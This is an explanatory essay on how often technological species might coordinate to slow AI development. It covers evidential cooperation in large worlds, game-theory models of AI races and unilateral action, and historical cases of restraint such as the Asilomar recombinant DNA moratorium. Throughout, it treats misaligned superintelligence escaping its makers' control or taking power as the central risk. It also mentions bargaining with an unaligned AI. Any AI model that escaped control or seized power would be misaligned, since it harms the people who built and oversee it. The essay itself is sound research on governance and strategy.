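# How often technological species could coordinate to slow their own AI development

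## What does the question ask, and what depends on the answer?

The question is what share of technological species would decide, as a whole, to slow their own AI development, and keep it slow long enough to matter. A technological species is an evolved species, human or alien, that becomes able to build advanced artificial intelligence. Humans are the only one anybody has observed. Such a species may go on to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds its makers at almost every intellectual task. (Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes intelligence that "far exceeds our own across the board".) Many researchers worry that a species could finish superintelligence before it knows how to control it, and a species that saw this coming could choose to slow down.

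The risk is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers wanted in ways that matter once it holds power. In *Implications of ECL*, the researcher Finnveden points out that a distant species might have values very different from human ones, and that an AI it built would still count as aligned if it shared those values. Anyone who benefits that AI's values also benefits the values of the species that built it, so Finnveden groups the two together. This divides the powerful actors in a large universe into those with evolved values (species and their aligned AIs) and misaligned AIs. "Evolved" doesn't imply good, since the first group would include even a cruel species that aligned its AI perfectly.

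### Why anyone counts civilizations they can never meet

People became interested in the share mostly through acausal trade, an idea from decision theory. This is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do. A small example shows how this works without telepathy.

Suppose two civilizations live so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One loves music, the other loves gardens, and each wants more of what it loves to exist anywhere, even out of sight. Each can use its spare resources to make one unit of what it loves or, because its planet happens to suit the other's taste, three units of what the other loves. Whatever the other does, each civilization gets one more unit of what it loves by keeping its resources for itself. But if both keep their resources, each gets only one unit, whereas each would get three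 if both gave. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the two civilizations think about such choices in much the same way, so that their decisions match with probability *p*. Musicians who give can expect 3*p* units of music. Musicians who keep can expect 1 + 3(1 − *p*), because they keep their own unit and receive three more if the gardeners decide differently and give. Giving is better when *p* is above two thirds. The musicians' choice is evidence about the gardeners' choice but does not cause it, just as one twin's exam answer is evidence about the other twin's.

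Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should act on evidence of this sort. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) lists the theories on each side. The evidence counts under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they indicate. It also counts under functional decision theory, in which agents choose as if they were setting the output of their whole way of deciding, and under some variants of causal decision theory. Standard causal decision theory ranks acts only by what they cause, so under it both civilizations should keep.

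Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter had named superrationality, to the whole cosmos. The resulting argument, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that one's own choice to cooperate is evidence that similar distant agents cooperate too. It requires a universe with a great many inhabitants. Treutlein thinks the universe probably is large or infinite, with vast numbers of civilizations in regions that can never affect each other. A civilization's choice may be only weak evidence about what any single stranger does, but across a trillion strangers the expected benefits of cooperation can add up to more than anything the civilization could achieve at home. According to the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, one usually wants to verify that a partner is cooperating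 in classic acausal trade, but doesn't need to in ECL.

Oesterheld argues that, to get the full gains, all the cooperators should pursue the same goal, an impartially weighted sum of what each of them values. Even a rough estimate of that sum requires some idea of who the cooperators are.

### What the count changes

If most species lose control of their AI, most potential partners are misaligned AIs, and a fair compromise among partners gives a lot of weight to whatever goals those AIs have. If many species slow down and keep control, more of the partners have evolved values, which humans have at least some basis for guessing. Finnveden notes that any value humans hold is proof that an evolved species can hold it, and he raises the possibility that far more aliens share a human concern about suffering than share any detailed human picture of a good future.

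Finnveden puts rough numbers on this in a companion essay, *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. He compares helping one's own values with helping those of a random distant civilization. Let *f* be the average overlap between one's own values and a random civilization's, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Someone who ignores ECL should care about the stranger's benefit *f* times as much as about an equal benefit to their own values. ECL multiplies that concern by

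1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*

where *a* is the average influence, in the evidential sense, that one's choice has over civilizations, weighted by how far they share one's values, and *b* is the same average weighted by how far they don't.

Finnveden estimates *f* at about 18%. He gives a one-in-three chance that his values will turn out to be simple ones that a third of evolved civilizations share, and a two-in-three chance that they are complicated and he would care about benefits to aliens 10% as much as about his own. He guesses that *b* is a third of *a*, which makes the multiplier about 2.5. He calls these "pretty wild guesses" and suspects that with more thought his answer would fall between 1.5 and 10.

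The 18% figure excludes misaligned AIs, which Finnveden considers afterwards. He judges that civilizations controlled by misaligned AI are not, in expectation, significantly more numerous than civilizations with evolved values. He also sees less reason to cooperate with the AIs, because their minds and situations are probably less similar to humans' than those of evolved aliens are. Adding a second group of about the same size can therefore at most double the value of helping distant civilizations in general, so he concludes that including the AIs doesn't change much.

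He gives no derivation for the claim about numbers, and equal numbers "in expectation" are compatible with very unequal actual numbers. For example, someone who thinks it equally likely that nearly every species loses control and that nearly every species keeps it will also expect equal numbers. The conclusion is sensitive to the actual ratio. If misaligned AIs outnumbered the evolved by nine to one, adding them would more than double the total unless the human link to them were at least nine times weaker.

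Some people who accept the theory doubt that it should change what anyone does. The post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* ("cause prio" being the choice of which problems to work on) grants that humans should in theory engage in ECL. But to act differently because of it, they would need counterparts with different values, and they would have to find out what those values are, in what proportions the counterparts hold them, and what to do about it. The post argues that the case for all this rests on very questionable premises. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) raises a related worry, that agents' decisions may be much more correlated with those of agents who already share their values. In Finnveden's formula, that would put *b* close to zero and the multiplier close to 1, so the number of strangers who are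 misaligned AIs would hardly matter for ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. If the doubters are right, the share of species that slow down loses most of its practical use for would-be cooperators, though it would still bear on what most of the powerful agents in the universe are like.

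### What counts as a coordinated slowdown

A coordinated slowdown is a deliberate pause or delay in AI development that binds everyone able to build it. To do its job it has to meet four conditions:

- The species notices the danger in time, while its AI is still too weak to take power.
- Every actor capable of building superintelligence agrees to hold back, or something compels it to.
- The limit holds, against cheats and against newcomers who were not capable when it began.
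- The time gained suffices for the species to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

Superintelligence that a species finishes only after all this is slow-built AI.

A species has to meet all four conditions, so its overall chance of success is lower than its chance at any one step. If it had a 70% chance at each step, given that it had passed the earlier ones, it would get through all four about 24% of the time. At 90% a step, it would get through about 66% of the time. The first three conditions, which are noticing a danger, binding rivals and keeping a limit in force, depend on science and politics, but how long the safety work takes depends largely on how hard the technical problem is. A species that showed restraint for fifty years, meaning it did not build something it could have built and had reason to want, would still fail if the safety work needed eighty.

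A delay has to hold only until the safety work is done and the species builds superintelligence, while a permanent ban has to hold for as long as the species lasts. Finnveden expects future actors to be much better placed than present humans to act on ECL, because they will know more about what other civilizations value and will decide directly how to use the resources of space. A species that permanently banned superintelligence would keep its evolved values but might never become that kind of actor, so it could add almost nothing to a count of capable partners.

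Slowness for other reasons doesn't count either. Some species may be too poor to build large computers, live on a planet short of the right metals, or not care much about thinking machines. They may get extra decades to study the problem without anybody having agreed to anything, and they may well end up with AI that shares their values, but that isn't evidence about whether species can coordinate.

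So the share of species that slow down differs from the share that end up with evolved values. Let *q* be the share of AI-building species that meet all four conditions, and *r* the chance that AI comes out aligned in the remaining species, whether through luck, unplanned slowness or an easy problem. The share with evolved values is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. For illustration, if *r* is 10%, raising *q* from 5% to 50% lifts the evolved share from 14.5% to 55%. If *r* is 90%, the same change lifts it only from 90.5% to 95%. Coordination therefore matters much more to the census if alignment is hard for a species in a hurry than if it is easy.

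### A share of what?

To state a share, one has to specify the set of cases being counted, which statisticians call the reference class. Three reference classes come up in this discussion, and people shift between them.

The widest group is all technological species, wherever they evolve. Astronomers already try to count a similar group. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, ask how often evolution has ever produced a technological species in the observable universe, "whether short- or long-lived". The AI question would exclude species that died out before they could build advanced AI. The remaining species could still differ in nearly everything, including how they reproduce, how they treat strangers, and how many governments they have.

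A narrower class consists of reruns of human history from some early date. One might imagine rerunning history a hundred times from the end of the last ice age and counting the runs in which people slow AI down. Human biology would stay roughly the same across the runs, but empires, religions, borders and the number of great powers when computers arrive would vary. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses the same device on a larger scale, where a very low frequency means that a technological species would evolve only once in 100 reruns of the universe's history.

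The narrowest class is the branches of the present human situation, which all start from today's governments, companies and chips. Some writers mean "branches" literally, in the sense of physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into versions where chance events turn out differently.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes a remark by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that shows how treacherous this last class is. Soares says that a 20% chance that humanity succeeds does not mean it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from here. He guesses that the present situation already settles the outcome many times over, but that nobody yet knows which way. Similarly, if a coin has landed under someone's hand, an onlooker rightly gives heads a 50% chance, but the hand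 would lift to show the same face in nearly every branch from that moment. Soares also calculates that if victory required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, about one branch in 38 sextillion would reach it.

Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, but his more interesting reply is that Soares has picked the wrong starting point. He asks, in effect, why Soares counts from now instead of from 200 years ago, or over any human civilization roughly like this one. Matolcsi wants to know whether a successful civilization might bargain with an AI on behalf of a failed one, and for that it is enough that similar civilizations sometimes succeed.

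Both could be right. If restraint depends mainly on how many rival powers exist when AI becomes possible, nearly all the branches from today would go the same way, while reruns from the ice age would split. If it depends instead on something in human nature, such as how readily people trust outsiders, the reruns would mostly agree too, and only the results across species would vary much. Humans might be among the species most or least likely to show restraint. All three shares would be close together only if the deciding factor were common to every technological species.

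The widest class matters most for ECL. Branches of present-day humanity contain the minds most like human ones, but they mostly hold human values already, and in Finnveden's formula a civilization with fully shared values adds nothing to the case for helping strangers. Only partners with different values could change what a cooperator does, and most of those are presumably aliens or AIs that aliens built.

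## Why might a species race even if most of its members would rather slow down?

A coordinated slowdown has to bind everyone able to build superintelligence. On Earth, the builders are a handful of companies and the governments that could take them over or shut them down. Another species might have clans or hives instead. What most members want matters only as far as it changes what the builders do, and each builder has to choose while guessing what the others will choose. A species could therefore end up in a race that hardly any of its members wanted.

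### Two games that are easy to confuse

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, the game the musicians and the gardeners faced. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this is often the wrong game, using a model simple enough to work by hand.

Two builders each decide whether to hold back or build. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds, there is some chance that its AI is misaligned, which is a disaster for both. Otherwise the builder wins and its rival loses. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. For illustration, let victory be worth 10, defeat −10 and disaster −90. If the chance of disaster is 5%, a lone builder can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The full set of payoffs, with the row builder's first, is a prisoner's dilemma:

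| 5% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **Build** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Building pays better whatever the rival does, since 5 beats 0 and −4.5 beats −14. Both therefore build, although both would have preferred the top left corner. Now raise the chance of disaster to 20% and leave everything else alone:

| 20% chance of disaster | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
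|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Build** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A builder now prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will too. If it expects the rival to build, it still prefers to build, because building gives it −18 and holding back gives it −26. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody holds back and one in which everybody races.

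The switch comes when the expected harm of building alone equals the expected benefit. If disaster is *k* times as bad as victory is good, this happens when the chance of disaster reaches 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so the post is right that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing still matters a lot, because it changes how much trust a builder needs. In the second table, holding back is the better bet if the builder thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to hold back. If the payoff for defeat were −50 instead of −10, that threshold would rise to 71%.

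To slow down together, the builders also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and another puts it at 20%. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but if it knows what the first believes, it will build too.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to states. Advocates of an American crash programme assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed enough to know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

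Rivals would therefore see the programme as a mortal threat and might attack its data centres before it finished. A machine able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat its owner if the owner lost control of it. A decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the machine. Even if the owner kept control, the few people running the machine would have overwhelming power over their own country, so a democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy. For these reasons, both states should prefer that nobody race. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

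Their illustrative payoffs, read to fit the accompanying text, are 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore think that verification, in which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, could work even if it were far from perfect.

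The best reply to Katzke and Futerman uses one of their own examples. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. It will build, since a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. That threshold is far stricter than one in nine, mainly because this government considers defeat as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman can answer that racing also brings risks of war and of tyranny at home. If those raised the total danger of building from 10% to 40%, the necessary confidence would drop to 60%. But the decision would then depend a good deal on how leaders compare being conquered with being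 dead, and there is no reason to expect every species to compare them in the same way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, because being the follower would be worse. In the bottom right corner of the second table, for example, each side accepts −18 to avoid −26. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That argument would be decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weaker in a stag hunt, where an agreement can succeed by changing only what each side expects the other to do.

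Slowing down is harder to coordinate when the builders are unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or pause to make their AI safe, which removes the risk but slows them down. In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, with moderate uncertainty about who would finish first, their formulas imply that both race if disaster is less than about 0.76 times as bad as victory is good. Between 0.76 and roughly 2.2, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Above that, each state pauses even if the other doesn't.

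Suppose one state is well ahead, with an 80% chance of winning if both pause, and disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races even if the leader sincerely offers to pause, because racing raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 35% and it has little to lose. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

### How a race sets the level of risk

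So far we have assumed that the danger is fixed, but builders in a hurry can increase it by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far they would cut those precautions.

In one model of an AI race, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers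 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to the real position of AI researchers who don't know how hard the problem is. Five teams compete, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*μ*, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is 0.005 × *s*. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.002. Every team keeps lowering its safety level until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%. In general, *n* teams settle at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that expression is 1 or more.

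The same method gives the risk when teams know more. With *μ* kept at 2, the formulas yield these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, teams are also less careful when they know how capable they and their rivals are than when they don't. A leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak will cut them to have any chance of winning.

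Extra teams can instead lower the risk when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When skill counts for little and enmity is low, a race in which everything is public can also be safer than one in which teams know only about themselves.

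Two features of the model limit its use for studying slowdowns. No team can decline to build, so the figures describe how dangerous a race would be once it had started. In the model, disaster is also never worse than a hated rival's victory, so teams lack the main reason that builders in the stag hunt had for holding back.

### The most optimistic builder

Someone may go ahead too early even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want only the common good, any one of whom could take a step that affects everyone. Each judges whether the step is wise, and some will be wrong. If each acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic agent determines whether the step is taken.

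The arithmetic is short. Say that building now would be a mistake, and that each of *n* builders independently has a probability *p* of misjudging this and proceeding. One builder holds back with probability 1 − *p*. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10%, the overall chance is 41% for five builders and 99.5% for fifty. To bring the chance for fifty builders down to 10%, each would have to be wrong only about 0.2% of the time, or about one-fiftieth as often. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

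The figures depend on the builders' errors being independent. Builders who read the same research and trust the same experts would tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, fifty would be no more dangerous than one. Real builders presumably fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. An independent-minded species would suffer more from the curse than a conformist one, though conformists would run a greater risk of all being wrong at once.

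Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which an agent gives weight to what the others think before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support this, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the point. This is a reasonable defence of acting alone in general, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because most rash inventions leave people alive to notice and correct the mistake, and superintelligence might not.

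### Talking, punishing and learning

The arguments above assume that each builder decides alone, and usually only once. If the builders can talk, the unilateralist's curse becomes much milder. Five builders who take a majority vote and obey it would proceed by mistake less than 1% of the time instead of 41%, again assuming independent errors. Obeying the vote is the hard part, because a builder who voted to proceed and lost still believes the others are too cautious.

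Talk also helps in a stag hunt, where it is in a builder's interest to keep a promise to hold back as long as it believes the others will keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise does little to prevent cheating unless cheating has later consequences. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show when those consequences are enough. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer expected harm *c*, and a careful country has a chance *x* of beating an accelerating one. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

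Let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 20% and *c* 10. A country that accelerates against a careful rival then gains 24 and loses 10, so both accelerate. But suppose the work proceeds in rounds and brings benefits before the final breakthrough. Each country gets 3 a round if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races alone. Each threatens to race permanently if the other ever races. If every round has a 5% chance of producing the final breakthrough, staying careful is worth 117 in the long run and cheating is worth 74. If the chance is 50%, staying careful is worth 63 and cheating 65. The threat stops working as the breakthrough gets close, because there may be no later round in which to punish a cheater.

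*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while knowledge of safety advances more slowly. Whenever the best AI is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, all-out racing isn't stable, and the firms can keep AI from getting ahead of safety knowledge even though each cares only about its own profits. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to stop it from slowing. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate risk, because a firm that can hide its newest systems can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

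In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The teams in that model have no agreement to keep, so they learn only how close their rivals are. Once builders have an agreement, they also need to know whether the others are keeping it, but a state that opens its laboratories to inspectors may expose its military secrets. Inspection also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which cooperation lasts only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either side gains from the pause.

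Better monitoring can make a race harder to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they could either stop at once or race to the end. Somewhat faster detection can then rule out stopping at once, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

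These models all leave out biology, which makes them useful for thinking about other species. They fairly consistently show that restraint comes more easily when builders see the danger as large and shared. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cumulative existential risk could create the conditions for cooperation. But the models can't show how often a species' builders would see the danger that way before it was too late, which we would need to know to estimate the share of species that slow down.

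### Competition as a filter on societies

A more sweeping argument is that the builders' preferences hardly matter. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, says that technology only opens doors, "but military and economic competition pushes us through." Societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to outcompete those that don't, and the ones that resist may lose their independence, as Japan nearly did after American steam warships arrived in 1853. Over the long run, adopters become the majority whether or not most people like the technology. Dafoe adds that other people's reactions can fully offset an attempt to resist. If one laboratory stops, for example, its customers and engineers may go to another.

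*Technological Change and the International System* uses two hundred years of data on technology adoption and finds some statistical support for the idea that countries take up new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. It also finds that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, so the pressure varies by place and time.

If Dafoe is right, the argument also applies to other species with rival societies. Over the long history before such a species developed advanced AI, the societies that adopted new technology eagerly would have absorbed or overtaken the reluctant ones. The societies in charge would then be the ones least used to restraint when they had to decide whether to slow AI development. A species that had always had a single government, or singleton, might have avoided this.

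One reply is that this kind of selection is slow. It works through conquest, imitation and decline, often over generations, while a species might go from its first useful AI to superintelligence in a few decades. Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks in hindsight. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

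Unlike most organisms subject to natural selection, people can foresee selection pressures. A government that expects to be outcompeted may rush to adopt a technology long before any rival could punish it for waiting. But a government that foresees a misaligned AI can refuse to build it, and competition gives it no reason to do otherwise, since a society that loses control of its AI doesn't gain an advantage over its rivals. Grace argues that building an AI that would greatly harm its makers on balance is as pointless as building any other useless machine. They might build it by mistake, but no deep economic force pushes them to. Dafoe himself accepts that people have some power to steer how a technology is developed, who develops it and what they use it for first.

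Superintelligence comes at the end of a long series of improvements, and nearly all the earlier ones make their owners richer or stronger. Competition therefore rewards each step, and no builder can be sure which one will be dangerous. Builders who wait until competition gives them a reason to stop would probably wait too long, so a species' builders would have to agree on a stopping point while going further still looked profitable.

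## How often have humans held back from a technology they could have built?

People have sometimes stopped developing a technology when continuing still looked profitable. Writers on AI disagree about how common this is, partly because they mean different things when they call a technology inevitable.

### Inevitable by when?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. If they neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach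 no matter how long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued.

The conjecture has no deadline, so a species that delayed superintelligence for 500 years and then built it would fit it as well as one that rushed. It therefore counts against permanent bans but has almost no bearing on slowdowns. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it. That may be reassuring about a bomb, which can sit unused for decades, but a misaligned superintelligence might act without anyone deciding to use it.

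Grace, who looks at the shorter run, argues that people pursue hardly any of the technologies open to them and commonly slow down even valuable ones out of caution. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning, though she is guessing at their economic value. She also thinks coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Many people find Victorian clothes attractive, for example, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would look odd.

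Bostrom could be right about the very long run and Grace about the next few decades. A slowdown depends on how many people hold back and how long they can keep doing so.

### The search for cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has looked for examples more systematically. He introduced his project in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. His list has about 160 candidate cases, but he calls it preliminary and says many of them need much more investigation. It includes restraint that one actor chose alone, that several actors coordinated, or that outsiders imposed. Maas also rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI, though he calls these ratings subjective.

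People developed some technologies later than they could have. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. People started on other technologies and then dropped them. The United States gave up its Vietnam-era weather control programmes after treaties against them, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Governments also dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. People refused outright to build some technologies. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

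Few of these cases come close to a coordinated slowdown. The weavers made no decision, and the sawmill investors were worried about the law rather than the sawmills themselves. Soviet officials could cancel their own network without anyone else's agreement.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The three cases it has investigated are nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost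 at only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.

The same essay explains how norms can outweigh such sums. An oil executive who paid to spray particles into the upper atmosphere would look like a villain. Regulators take the blame for approving something harmful, but they get little credit for approving something good and no punishment for blocking it. Such norms can be fragile. Scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

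AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that the people who held back may not have been able to collect the benefits. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. If nobody in particular stood to get rich, the temptation was weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

### Recombinant DNA

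Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She and Berg hoped to learn how the virus causes cancer. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people and urged Berg to stop. Mertz dropped the experiment.

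Other scientists soon went ahead with similar work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in 1973 to clone frog genes in *E. coli*. Frog genes were less alarming than tumour genes, but they used the method Mertz had given up about two years earlier.

In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues then published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the danger. One kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the other joined the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but they universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies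 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, despite some loud objections, that most of the work should resume under strict rules. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommends containment proportionate to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers. It also lists experiments to put off, such as cloning toxin genes. During the meeting, participants realised that they could engineer bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment.

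This case looks more like a coordinated slowdown than any other here. Scientists noticed a possible danger early, everyone stopped, and they used the time to find safer methods before resuming. But stopping was easy because they lost only a few months, nobody yet had a product to sell, and the NIH funded the great majority of the research, so it could punish offenders by withdrawing their funding.

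Researchers became less disciplined as money entered the field. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's team discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones, although they eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours spread.

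Genentech legally avoided the guidelines' rules on natural human DNA by using an insulin gene that chemists had synthesised from scratch, and it had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that companies without NIH funding have followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech's experience suggests, though, that a firm may comply partly because it has found a faster method that the rules allow.

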